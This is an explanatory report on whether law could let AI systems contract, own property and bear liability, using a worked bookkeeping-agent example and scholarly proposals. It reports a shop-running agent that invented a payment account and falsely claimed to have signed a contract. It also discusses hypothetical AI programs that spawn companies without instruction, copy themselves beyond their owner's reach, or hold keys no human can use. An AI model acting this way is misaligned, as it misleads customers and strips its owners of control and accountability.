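# What Institutions Would AI Systems Need to Become Independent Economic Actors?

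## What would it mean for an AI system to be an independent economic actor?

An independent economic actor owns property, makes contracts, pays its own debts and answers in court for the harm it causes. Adults and companies do all of this, but AI systems do none of it on their own account. An AI agent (a program that takes a general instruction, then plans and carries out the steps with little supervision) can already buy, sell and negotiate, but it does so for a person or company that owns the money and is liable for any harm. No legal system is known to recognise an AI system as an owner in its own right.

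General-purpose agents are recent commercial products. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give two examples from OpenAI. Operator, released in January 2025, uses a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling, and Codex, released that May, carries out long software tasks. They expect instructions to become more general, as in the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's example of telling an agent to use $100,000 to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Whoever gives that instruction cannot know in advance which contracts the agent will enter. Simpler electronic agents already conclude trades and negotiate digital contracts for their users, as the legal scholar Chesterman notes in *From Slaves to Synths* (2026).

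Several proposals would loosen AI systems' ties to their owners. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*, and a draft law in Delaware from the same month would create a company that AI agents manage. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that giving AI systems the private-law rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage would lower the risk of violent conflict with humans. In *Should AIs be people too?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk think tank, Brakel (2026) calls AI personhood "a profoundly bad idea". Much of this disagreement comes from the word "person", which lawyers use differently from most people.

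### Personhood as a bundle

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name. Lawyers have mostly treated legal personhood as a yes-or-no matter. *Legal Personhood* (Kurki, 2023) uses the term "Orthodox View" for the position that everything is either a person or a thing. In one common version of this view, holding any legal right or duty is enough to make something a person.

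The Orthodox View gives odd results. Animal welfare laws protect cows in ways that look a lot like rights, yet hardly any lawyer would call a cow a legal person. Slaves in the American South counted as property for most purposes, but prosecutors could charge them with crimes and they could appeal their convictions. Kurki's most relevant example is a Virginia statute that gives small robots delivering shopping along the pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". If the statute is read literally, the Orthodox View implies that Virginia has already made these robots legal persons. But a driver who crushes one presumably owes compensation to its owner, and nothing to the robot.

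Kurki's alternative, the Bundle Theory, describes personhood as a collection of separable rights and duties, with no single item that every person must have. The passive items, which require no ability to act, include protection of life and liberty, the capacity to own property, standing in court, and immunity from becoming someone else's property. The active items include the power to make contracts without a representative and legal responsibility for one's own wrongs. A baby has all of the passive items and none of the active ones, so she can own a house but needs someone else to sell it for her.

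Kurki admits that the theory blurs the line between persons and non-persons, and that the Orthodox View is much easier to explain. The blurred line matters little for AI systems, because a legislature would have to choose the items one at a time anyway. Scherer (2016), in *If AI Systems Can Be “Persons,” What Rights Should They Have?*, finds only one fixed minimum, the right to sue and the liability to be sued, and would decide every other right separately. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) go furthest in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, where they propose tailored bundles, such as one that lets courts punish an AI system but doesn't give it a vote.

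An economic actor needs only a small part of the bundle, namely private-law rights and the duties that go with them. Brakel calls this "thin" personhood, the kind that companies have, and contrasts it with the "thick" kind that includes voting and free speech. The distinction is useful, but at least in the United States, courts can add "thick" rights to a "thin" legal person in ways that nobody had in mind when the legal form was new. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on companies' election spending because the limits violated the companies' freedom of speech. European law, however, mostly excludes companies from human-rights protection.

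### Companies, rivers and consciousness

Most legal systems recognise two kinds of legal person. Natural persons are human beings, who are legal persons simply because they are human. Juristic persons are created by law, and the company is the standard example. Roman cities already owned property and made contracts in their own names. Medieval monks could not own anything, so their monasteries owned property instead. Pope Innocent IV declared such bodies to be fictional persons, which had their own assets but could not be excommunicated. The English and Dutch East India Companies, founded in 1600 and 1602, brought juristic personhood into large-scale trade.

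None of this depended on whether a monastery or a trading company could think or feel. Chesterman separates two kinds of reasons for granting legal personhood. Instrumental reasons are that it helps people trade or assign responsibility, while inherent reasons are that the entity matters morally and deserves protection for its own sake. Companies are legal persons for instrumental reasons alone. Whether an AI system is conscious bears only on the inherent reasons, so a legislature could let an AI system hold a bank account without answering that question, much as New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that the river was aware of anything. Equally, a conscious AI system might deserve protection from cruelty but have no use for a bank account.

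The analogy with companies is imperfect, though. Chesterman points out that companies are made up of humans, and that their decisions can ultimately be traced to a human. Scherer similarly notes that a company can't do anything until a human acts for it, whereas autonomous systems are meant to act without anyone telling them to. Chesterman concludes that legal systems could make AI systems legal persons but don't have to, and that for now they shouldn't.

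### Principals, companies and insurance policies

"Agent" has a different meaning in law than in computing. A legal agent acts for someone else, the principal, and the agent's acts bind the principal. When a shop assistant sells a kettle, for example, the shop is bound by the sale. Hadfield and Koh explain that the principal is bound only by acts within the authority it gave the agent, or appeared to give. A shop assistant who sold the building would probably not bind the shop. An AI agent is not a legal agent in the full sense because it is not a person. Chesterman compares it to a pen, whose mistakes are the writer's responsibility.

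Kurki illustrates the company with a vet, Mary, who sets up a one-person company called Mary Inc. to run her practice. Mary now has two legal "masks" and can sign contracts and own things through either. Suppose Mary Inc. owns the X-ray machine and Mary owns the house. If Mary gambles away her savings, her creditors can go after her shares in the practice but cannot directly seize the X-ray machine, because the company's assets are separate from hers. Limited liability protects Mary's own assets from the company's creditors. If an employee botches an operation and the practice owes more than it has, Mary loses what she put into the company but keeps her house, and the pet's owner does not recover the rest. Courts can set this protection aside when someone has used a company for fraud or injustice.

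An insurance policy is a contract in which the policyholder pays a premium and the insurer promises to pay for stated losses, up to a limit. Liability insurance, the kind that matters most here, pays what the policyholder owes to other people. Policies also list exclusions, which are losses the insurer will not pay for. The insurer sets the premium by estimating how often losses will occur and how large they will be, usually from the past losses of similar policyholders.

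### Four stages of a bookkeeping agent

Suppose an accountant, Dana, uses a program to help keep the books of 300 small firms, each of which pays her $200 a month. One year the program applies the wrong sales-tax rate for one of her clients, a bakery, and the tax office fines the bakery $20,000. Who has to pay depends on how independent of Dana the program has become.

At the first stage, the program is a tool that sorts receipts. Dana checks the result and files the returns herself. At the second stage, it is a supervised agent. It writes to clients, files returns, sends bills and accepts new customers within limits Dana has set, and she reviews a sample of its work each week. Her legal position hardly changes between these two stages, even though her working life changes a great deal.

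At the third stage, Dana moves the business into an AI-managed company. The agent sets prices and decides which clients to take or drop, but Dana still owns the shares and can close the company. At the last stage, the program is a self-owning AI, which holds its own assets and makes its own contracts without Dana or any other human or company behind it.

| Stage | Who owns the fees | Who signs up a new client | Whom the bakery sues | Whom the insurer covers |
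|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Dana | Dana | Dana | Dana |
| Supervised agent | Dana | The agent, in Dana's name | Dana | Dana, if her policy extends to the agent's errors |
| AI-managed company | The company, whose shares Dana owns | The agent, in the company's name | The company | The company |
| Self-owning AI (hypothetical) | The AI system | The AI system, in its own name | The AI system | The AI system |

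Leibo and colleagues describe how the last row could happen by accident. Someone designs a system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, then dies, and the system keeps running for years until it harms somebody. Death alone would not usually leave a program without an owner, since Dana's heirs would inherit the software with the rest of the estate. Leibo and colleagues also raise a harder case, in which the system runs on open-source code from contributors all over the world and nobody can identify its owner.

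Each stage is a position on several scales. Kurki grades AI personhood by how separate the AI system's rights and duties are from its owner's, by whether anyone can cancel the contracts it makes, and by how often it bears final responsibility for harm. A tool ranks lowest on all three scales and a self-owning AI highest, but a system in between can rank high on one and low on another. A legislature could give the bookkeeping agent its own fund for paying claims and still let Dana cancel any contract within a week.

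Hadfield and Koh see a difficulty with keeping AI agents in the supervised stage and requiring every agent that makes contracts to have a registered human or company that answers for everything it does. Few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an agent told to "make $1 million" will do many such things. They also describe personhood, in which the AI system holds assets in its own name that a court can seize. This removes the need to find a responsible human, but it has many other requirements.

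### What the bakery would need

Suppose the fine arrives at the last stage. To get her $20,000, the bakery's owner depends on six things: identity, capacity to contract, title to assets, a source of compensation, insurance, and a court that can enforce its judgments.

A client with a claim against an AI bookkeeper has to identify the system she is claiming against. This is hard when the program may run as many copies at once and may have changed since it did her books. Leibo and colleagues call the missing quality "addressability", a stable name under which other people can find the system, communicate with it and hold it to its obligations. She also has to show that there was a contract, so the AI system must have had the capacity to make one. The fees it collected must belong to it, rather than to the hosting company or to whoever knows the password. It must also have enough money left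 to pay her, and a system that spends every month's fees on computing power will not.

The AI system also needs insurance, because some mistakes cost more than any sensible reserve could cover. If the wrong tax rate costs each of the 300 clients $20,000, the bill is $6 million, while the system collects only $60,000 a month in fees. Finally, a court has to be able to order the AI system to pay and enforce the order if it doesn't. Leibo and colleagues find a precedent in maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship itself when the owner is out of reach. A court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the debt.

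Each of these loses much of its value without the others. An insurer cannot cover a system it cannot identify, because it would not know whether the program that made an error is the one in the policy, or whether a clean record belongs to a careful system or to a new copy of a careless one. Identity in turn has little use unless institutions act on it. Hadfield and Koh recount that in ancient Athens, registration in a village unit was part of citizenship, which gave access to land ownership and the courts. American firms likewise register with a state to sue and be sued in its courts, but AI agents have no equivalent.

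The right to sue an AI system is of little use unless the system owns assets that a court can seize. Chesterman imagines a self-driving car that is its own legal person, so that its manufacturer can tell victims to seek compensation from the car, which would be "an empty formality if that 'person' owns nothing". Even if the system has money, the bakery could win its case and collect nothing if only the program can open the account. A cloud provider that could not collect a debt from the bookkeeping agent would ask for payment in advance. Insurance can partly replace assets, since a system with little money and a good policy can still pay its victims. But the system must be able to enter into the insurance contract and pay the premium with its own money.

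Human traders get most of these things from birth registration, adulthood and a bank account. A company gets several of them at once when its founders file the papers: a registered name, the power to contract, assets separate from its owners', and an address where claimants can serve court documents. An AI-managed company would therefore require much less change to present law than a self-owning AI. The same filing usually also brings limited liability, and Brakel worries that a firm could set up an AI entity to take risks the firm would not take itself, then let it fail when the claims come in.

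## Can an AI agent make a binding contract today?

An AI agent can form a binding contract for its owner but cannot itself be a party to one. If Dana's bookkeeping agent accepts a new client while she is asleep, the contract is between Dana and the client. American lawmakers settled this point around 2000, with much simpler programs in mind. Their rules work well as long as the agent does roughly what its owner wanted.

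### The statutes

Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide from the law firm Proskauer. Section 14 of the Act covers contracts made by machines. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, which follows the model almost word for word, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A program and a human can also form one, as when someone orders a book from a website.

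Contracts normally require two parties who intend to make one, and programs in 1999 had no intentions. The Act's drafters answered that the intention comes from how people program and use the machine. They give the example of a carmaker whose computer orders parts from a supplier's computer, which confirms the order and arranges delivery. Somebody set up the carmaker's computer to buy parts, even though nobody there chose that particular order. The drafters therefore treat an electronic agent as a tool of whoever uses it. They also foresaw programs that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if such programs arrived.

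Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress left it to other law to determine when an action is attributable to someone, but the rule applies only if there is a person to bind.

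The most recent international text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. It has no force until a legislature enacts it. The Model Law expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which may respond differently to the same input, as today's AI agents do. Under Article 5, a contract cannot be challenged solely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to a person by the procedure the parties agreed on or, if there is none, to the person who used the system to take that action.

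The guide published with the Model Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) lists facts that would help a court identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. Dana is the obvious candidate on all of these. She cannot avoid attribution just because the result surprised her. The guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality, and its drafters avoided calling a system's output a "decision" in case that implied a will. The guide also separates attribution from liability, so Article 7 identifies Dana as the person behind the agent's action, and ordinary contract law then determines what she owes.

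### Actual and apparent authority

When a human agent makes a contract for someone else (the principal), courts ask whether the agent had authority. Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. Apparent authority exists when the principal has given the other party to the contract good reason to think the agent may make the deal.

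Suppose Dana tells a human office manager to spend no more than $500 on any one purchase, and he orders a $900 printer from a shop that has filled his orders for years. He had no actual authority to buy it. Dana still has to pay, because she let the shop believe he was authorized to buy for her and never mentioned a limit.

These rules fit software badly. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to "reasonably believe" something about Dana's wishes, or how a court would find out. Hadfield and Koh say that the goals developers give AI systems are like incomplete contracts, which cannot provide for every situation. They conclude that nobody can be sure what an agent is optimising, even when it is clearly optimising something. Apparent authority also fits badly, because it relies heavily on job roles. Customers know roughly what a shop assistant may sell, but they cannot tell from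 an AI agent's polite emails whether its limit is $50 or $50,000.

A human agent is also someone others can sue. An agent who claims authority he lacks is usually liable to the outsider for the loss, and one who disobeys instructions may have to compensate his principal. Dana's software cannot be liable to the outsider or to her. She may have a claim against the company that supplied it, but UNCITRAL's Model Law does not address that relationship.

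American courts might not apply agency law. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. On that view, the bookkeeping program's order is Dana's order. UNCITRAL, by contrast, did not intend Article 7 to displace agency law. The two approaches usually lead to the same result, but they can differ when the program acts against its instructions.

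### Three contracts by the bookkeeping agent

In the easiest case, Dana lets the agent spend up to $500 on anything the business needs, and it buys a $90 subscription to a database of sales-tax rates. The contract binds Dana even though she never saw the terms. She cannot cancel it just because she would have preferred a cheaper database.

Suppose the agent ignores the limit and buys a $6,000 annual licence for tax software. Under agency law, the seller has to show that Dana's own conduct made the agent's authority believable. Giving the agent the firm's email address and credit card may well be enough, and if Dana paid a similar bill last year, that would be stronger evidence. The argument fails if the seller knew about the $500 limit. If the court instead treats the agent as a tool, a limit that Dana kept to herself makes no difference.

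Under Article 8 of the Model Law, which countries can leave out when they enact the rest, the seller cannot rely on the order if Dana could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. Dana would probably fail this test, because a $6,000 licence is a normal purchase for a bookkeeping firm and the seller had no reason to be suspicious. Her case would be stronger if the agent had ordered 6,000 licences for a business with one employee.

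A company can also be liable for what its software tells customers before they buy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page on the same website ruled this out, and the airline refused him the discount. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

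*Moffatt* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided the case, so other courts do not have to follow it, and the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract. Still, a higher court seems unlikely to accept Air Canada's argument, because a business could then avoid responsibility for false statements by having software make them.

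The third contract involves a pricing mistake. Dana charges $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, but the agent misplaces the decimal point and offers a café a year of bookkeeping for $24. The café's owner accepts within a minute. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets a human cancel after making an error while dealing with a program that gave no chance to correct it, as long as the human reports the error promptly, returns what was received and has not benefited from it. This rule does not help Dana because it does not excuse errors that the program makes.

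Dana has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. Courts generally won't let a buyer enforce an offer that the buyer had reason to know was a mistake, and a price 99% below the one on Dana's website is good evidence of that. Article 8 would probably also protect her. But if the agent had offered the café $150 a month, Dana would have to honour the offer, because that price looks like an ordinary discount.

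### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The pricing case is harder if the café also uses an agent and that agent accepts the $24 offer before any human sees it. The café's owner is then unaware of the mistake because she doesn't know the contract exists.

Singapore's highest court faced a version of this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside price data, which left few offers on the market. The exchange's software then began closing out customers' positions at whatever price was available. B2C2's programmer had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, while the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. As a result, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach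 of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because B2C2 must have known that the price was a mistake. The majority held that such programs have no knowledge, so the court had to look at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades. He had set the fallback price to protect B2C2 in abnormal conditions, and had not expected it to produce trades based on someone else's mistake. B2C2 therefore won its contract claim. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and any trader would have seen that something had gone badly wrong.

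The majority's test suited B2C2's program, which was deterministic and did exactly what one identifiable person had written, but it does not suit the café's agent. The engineers who trained the underlying model have never heard of Dana, and the café's owner may have written only "find me a cheap bookkeeper". Neither had any view about a $24 offer. Lord Mance's test works better here because it does not depend on who programmed the agent. However, it would make traders in fast automated markets less sure that a completed trade was final.

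The trial judge in *Quoine* suggested that the law might have to develop for AI systems that could be said to have a mind of their own. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule under which a user's state of mind could be inferred from how the system was designed and deployed, but they dropped it and left the matter to judges. Delaware's draft law would instead create presumptions about what an AI system knows and intends.

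### Signed payment mandates

Some of these disputes are about evidence. If the $6,000 licence leads to a lawsuit, Dana will say she set a $500 limit, and the seller will say nobody mentioned it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is a technical standard for recording such limits in a form that other parties can check. It uses "mandates", which are digitally signed statements. The signature shows which key signed the statement and reveals any later changes.

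In the version Google announced, an "intent mandate" records what the user wants the agent to buy. If the user is present, the agent shows her the goods and the price, and she signs a "cart mandate" for that exact purchase. If she is away, she signs a detailed intent mandate in advance with conditions such as a maximum price, and the agent can complete the purchase once those conditions are met. The bank and the card network receive a separate mandate showing that an agent was involved.

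A mandate with a $500 cap would largely solve Dana's second case, because a seller who can read the cap cannot reasonably believe the agent may spend $6,000. The signature can also be useful under existing law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets a party use a security procedure as evidence of who sent an order, and Article 7 of the Model Law gives priority to a procedure the parties have agreed on.

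But mandates leave some questions unsettled. A signature proves that somebody used Dana's key, but that could have been a thief. It doesn't show whether an instruction to buy "whatever the business needs" covers a $400 office chair, or determine who bears the loss if a dishonest seller tricks the agent into a bad purchase under the cap. Parties can settle some of this in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes standard clauses for businesses, although the European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 draft. Standard clauses help less when a business meets a new agent every few minutes.

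### Agents that run shops

Trials with real money show how an agent's errors create contract problems. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI-testing company Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent chose stock, set prices, dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack and asked humans to do the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

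Some of the losses came from poor judgement. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let customers talk it into discounts. Other errors were closer to Dana's cases. The agent told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist, and it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models did better. They still showed interest in a contract fixing the price of onions to be delivered months later, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

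Anthropic's later Project Deal tested agents on both sides of a sale. Claude agents represented 69 employees, each with a budget of $100, in a market for their personal belongings. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods. In parallel runs, employees represented by a stronger model got better prices, but those with a weaker one did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Hadfield and Koh cite bargaining experiments in which AI agents differed widely in their ability to get good deals. None of the doctrines above would help someone whose agent simply bargained badly.

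These trials are evidence of what agents can do, but only weak evidence of how disputes would turn out. The sums were small, the customers were mostly colleagues who enjoyed testing the agent, and humans or companies backed the deals in both projects.

### Contracts with no principal

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to become "consumers of law" that use contracts and courts to pursue their goals. He imagines a startup whose founder hands most of the work to AI agents. One buys market data, another negotiates a patent licence and a third closes a deal with investors. If the data never arrives, an agent might sue for a refund. In practice, the startup would be the party to the contracts and the lawsuit, and the agents would do the work of employees or lawyers.

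Without the startup, the rules in this section would have no legal person to bind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act defines a transaction as occurring between two or more persons, and it counts humans, companies and other legal entities as persons, but not programs. The E-SIGN Act requires a "person to be bound", and the Model Law requires a person who uses the system. Registering the agent under a name would not by itself make it a party to a contract.

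A court faced with a self-owning AI bookkeeper would probably look for a human or company to treat as its user, perhaps whoever launched it or receives its fees. If neither exists, the bakery has no contract. It then has nobody to sue for breach if the system stops filing its tax returns, and nobody can sue the bakery if it stops paying the $200 monthly fee.

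## Can an AI system own property or hold money?

An AI bookkeeper with no human or company behind it could not make a contract, but it could easily control money using cryptocurrency. A cryptocurrency wallet is software that stores a private key, a long secret number. The network carries out any transfer signed with the right key, without checking who or what signed it. If Dana gives her program a wallet and the bakery pays the $200 fee into that wallet, the program can soon spend the money on server time.

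The program then controls the money, but Dana has title to it, meaning ownership that a court will enforce. Similarly, a valet controls a car while parking it but does not own it.

### What title adds

Controlling money is enough to spend it, so legal title matters mostly when something goes wrong. If a thief copies the key and empties the wallet, Dana can sue to get the coins back and ask a court to freeze them if they turn up at an exchange. A program with no person or company behind it can't do either.

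Title also makes it possible to borrow against property. A lender who takes the coins as collateral needs to know that the borrower had the right to pledge them and that nobody else has a better claim. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, lists the loss of collateral among the problems caused by unclear ownership, along with idle property and poor maintenance.

When a business becomes insolvent, legal ownership of the assets it holds affects who gets paid first. Many customers of the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, which went bankrupt in 2022, thought they owned the coins in their accounts. A judge ruled that about $4.2 billion of cryptocurrency in its interest-bearing accounts belonged to Celsius, because its terms of use had transferred ownership to the company. Those customers became unsecured creditors, who are among the last to be paid.

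If Dana dies, title to the coins passes to her heirs, whatever the program does with the key. But title doesn't give them control, and if the key is lost, nobody can move the coins.

### Bank accounts and wallets

A program cannot open a bank account in its own name. American anti-money-laundering rules require banks to identify their customers, and they define a customer as a person, which includes companies and trusts but not software. The bank must collect a name, an address and an identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is human. It must also verify the customer's identity, typically with a passport or driving licence for a human and registration papers for a company. A person can give a program access to their account, and a company can have an AI agent manage its account, but the money belongs to the person or company.

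Fagan cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's suggestion that banks could allow transactions between accounts with no named owners, requiring only a passcode. Regulators want owners named so that they can trace laundered money and unpaid tax, and they would probably worry more about an anonymous program than about an anonymous human.

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes that agents do without banks. An agent would generate the keys to its own cryptocurrency wallet, earn cryptocurrency by selling services, and use it to pay for computing power and electricity. The keys can be kept in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip designed to keep its contents secret even from the machine's operator, so in principle no human could move the money. Xu also points out that payment processors' minimum fees of about $0.30 rule out the payments of $0.001 or less that agents might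 make to each other. These fees are a good reason to give wallets to supervised agents too.

Xu describes such agents as owning assets, but a wallet gives them only control. Xu relies on smart contracts instead of courts. These programs hold a payment and release it once they receive proof that the work is done. This works for a computation that another program can check, but works badly for the bakery's tax return, which may look fine until the tax office objects a year later. Xu would also let agents pledge their reputation as collateral, but if a borrower defaults on $10,000, the lender cannot sell that reputation to recover the money.

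### An AI system that leaves its owner

Fagan asks what happens when an AI system's link to its owner weakens or breaks, and takes up a scenario from the economist Tyler Cowen in which agents create new agents without instructions from any human. Cowen suggests that nobody would own the new agents. They might then pay no tax and undercut both human workers and taxed programs, so people would have a reason to disown their programs on paper while still using them. Cowen thinks this would be a bad outcome, and Fagan thinks ordinary property law can avoid it.

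In Fagan's test case, a company called Parent, Inc. builds a program called Orphan AI and gives it a general instruction to generate profit. The program searches a patent database for existing inventions that a new one could link. It suggests the missing inventions to Parent's employees and markets licences. The employees handle the patents because American law recognises only humans as inventors. Orphan AI finds some linking inventions that Parent doesn't know about. It creates a second program and sets up a new company, Orphan, Inc., which uses these discoveries to sell medical diagnostic software. The new company keeps its algorithm secret and makes large profits.

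Parent clearly owns Orphan AI, since Parent built it. A court could instead treat the program as Parent's agent, but Fagan finds that this makes no practical difference, because Parent takes the profits and is liable for the harm either way.

The case of Orphan, Inc. is harder. Under present law the company probably could not continue, since a company needs humans or other legal persons behind it, except perhaps for a short time. Fagan therefore supposes that the law has changed. Parent could still claim compensation for the use of its inventions, and because the diagnostic software depends on them completely, he regards everything the software earns as essentially Parent's. This does not settle who owns the company itself.

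Fagan's answer is accession, a family of old rules that give a new thing to the owner of something closely connected to it. A calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and interest on a deposit usually belongs to the owner of the deposit. He admits that AI fits these examples poorly, because a calf needs its mother while a spawned program can run indefinitely on the other side of the world. He finds a better match in the rule for mixed goods, which gives the product to whoever supplied the more valuable ingredient. Orphan AI did the searching and selling, but Parent's contribution was arguably more valuable because Orphan AI could do neither until Parent built it.

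There is also a reasonable argument for Orphan, Inc. The philosopher David Hume listed several reasons for treating one part of a compound object as the main part, including that its existence is "more separate and independent". Fagan decides between the two sides on economic grounds. He argues that companies would invest less in developing programs if they could not keep what the programs' offspring earned. He would give Parent everything, because sharing the profits would weaken the incentive to invest.

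The economic argument is weaker than it looks because Parent did not foresee Orphan, Inc., and an unexpected windfall cannot encourage anyone to build anything. Fagan himself reasons similarly when he argues that losing a program by accident does not discourage people from creating programs. In his example, a program is worth $100 and costs $91 to build. A creator who expects a 10% chance of losing it values it at only $90 and won't build it, but one who never considers the possibility will. The best reply is that a company that tells its program to "generate profit" expects some surprises, even if it cannot predict which ones.

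### Finders keepers

Accession requires a known creator. Suppose Dana's program copies itself to a rented cloud server, every record of its origin disappears, and it keeps billing clients and paying for the server from a wallet. Fagan would give ownership of the program to the first person to take control of it, as the law often does with wild animals and lost banknotes.

Fagan's choice of owner depends on where the program runs. If it runs on a firm's own closed server, Fagan would give it to the firm, because it almost certainly came from there. If it runs on Amazon's cloud, Amazon has no special claim, since it only rented the space and has no more incentive than anyone else to improve the program. Ownership would instead go to whoever first gained decrypted access to the code, which is easy to verify.

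Fagan says less about the money in the wallet. Presumably whoever captures the program also gets the key, and future fees go to the new owner. Past earnings are harder to assign, because courts generally want evidence that an owner meant to give something up before they treat it as abandoned, and someone who loses a program by accident has not given up what it earned.

A first-possession rule would discourage people from pretending to lose their programs. A creator who hides his connection to a profitable program to avoid tax or lawsuits would risk losing it to a stranger who can decrypt it. Someone who has really lost a program would have a reason to look for it quickly. But both effects depend on the program being worth capturing. Few people would spend a month breaking into one that earns $40 a year or sends phishing emails. Fagan suggests that governments or charities pay a bounty for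 capturing such programs. He would not make the government the default owner, because without rivals it would have little reason to capture programs quickly.

This probably would not work well in practice. From the outside, an ownerless program may look just like one whose owner values privacy, so a rule that rewards break-ins would endanger both. Fagan acknowledges that hacking cloud credentials is currently illegal, and legislators would have to permit it. Bounties could also tempt people to release harmful programs and then collect the reward for catching them. The program's old debts are another problem. If the finder has to pay them, he may leave the program alone, and if he doesn't, the creator can arrange for a friend to find it to shed the debts.

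Fagan also considers letting the AI system own property itself. He rejects this as a solution because the system could create untraceable programs and hide its income in them.

### Could an AI system own itself?

A fully self-owning AI would own its hardware and its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Hardware is the simpler case. A server is a physical object, so an AI system cannot own one for the same reason it cannot own a van.

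Weights are a file that anyone with access can copy perfectly, so owning them would mostly mean having the right to stop others from copying, changing or deleting them. Dana's program probably has no weights of its own and instead sends requests to a developer's model, which serves many other customers with the same weights. If the program owned the weights because it runs on them, every other agent that uses the model would have an equally good claim. The distinctive parts of her program are its instructions, records and notes about clients.

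Creditors can normally seize what a debtor owns, and an AI system's most valuable asset may be its own weights. If the bakery's owner could seize them to recover her $20,000, she would end up owning the bookkeeper. A legislature could prevent this by granting two items from Kurki's bundle together, the capacity to own property and immunity from being property, but creditors would then have less to collect.

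### State bans on AI personhood

Some American legislators want to prevent AI systems from ever owning property. Idaho and Utah are the only states known to have banned AI personhood, and *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces the history of both bans.

| State | Status as of October 2026 | What the law or bill would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since July 2022 | Granting personhood to AI |
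| Utah | In force since May 2024 | Government bodies, including courts, granting or recognising AI personhood |
| Missouri | Senate committee hearing in March 2026; not known to have passed | AI owning property, being a person or spouse, or managing or directing a company |
| Ohio | Introduced in 2025; not known to have passed | Much the same as in Missouri |
| Oklahoma | Reached the Senate in April 2026; apparently stalled | Granting personhood to AI |
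| Washington and South Carolina | Bills reported; neither is known to have passed | AI personhood |
| Kentucky | Proposed in September 2026 | AI being a person or a shield from criminal liability |

Idaho's ban on legal personhood, in the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), covers AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. It preserves the status of companies and other entities that Idaho recognised before July 2022, but does not define personhood. Liebman says the first draft had no exception for companies and left out the word "nonhuman", so its ban on personhood for animals could have included humans. The sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, brought a replacement within a week.

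AI was a minor topic in the Idaho debate. Nichols told a Senate committee that the farming industry had raised the issue because it feared personhood for livestock. She knew of no campaign for nonhuman personhood in Idaho and called her bill "proactive". Her main AI example was a planned robot brothel in Texas whose machines were supposedly about to receive workers' rights. Liebman regards such stories as apocryphal. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, which analyses bills in the state, gave a more serious reason, that people have a right to own and control technology. A system that became a person might stop being its owner's property. Senator Michelle Stennett objected that denying personhood to other nonhuman things was inconsistent while companies had it.

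The Utah Code (2024) is more precise, defining legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of a person other than an individual. The ban therefore covers corporate as well as human personhood. It is less clear whether the ban would stop Utah from giving an AI system one right, such as the right to own a wallet. If "the legal rights and obligations" means the whole set, a single right might be allowed. Senator Michael Kennedy seemed to have something similar in mind when he said that legislators could give the Great Salt Lake rights without making it a person.

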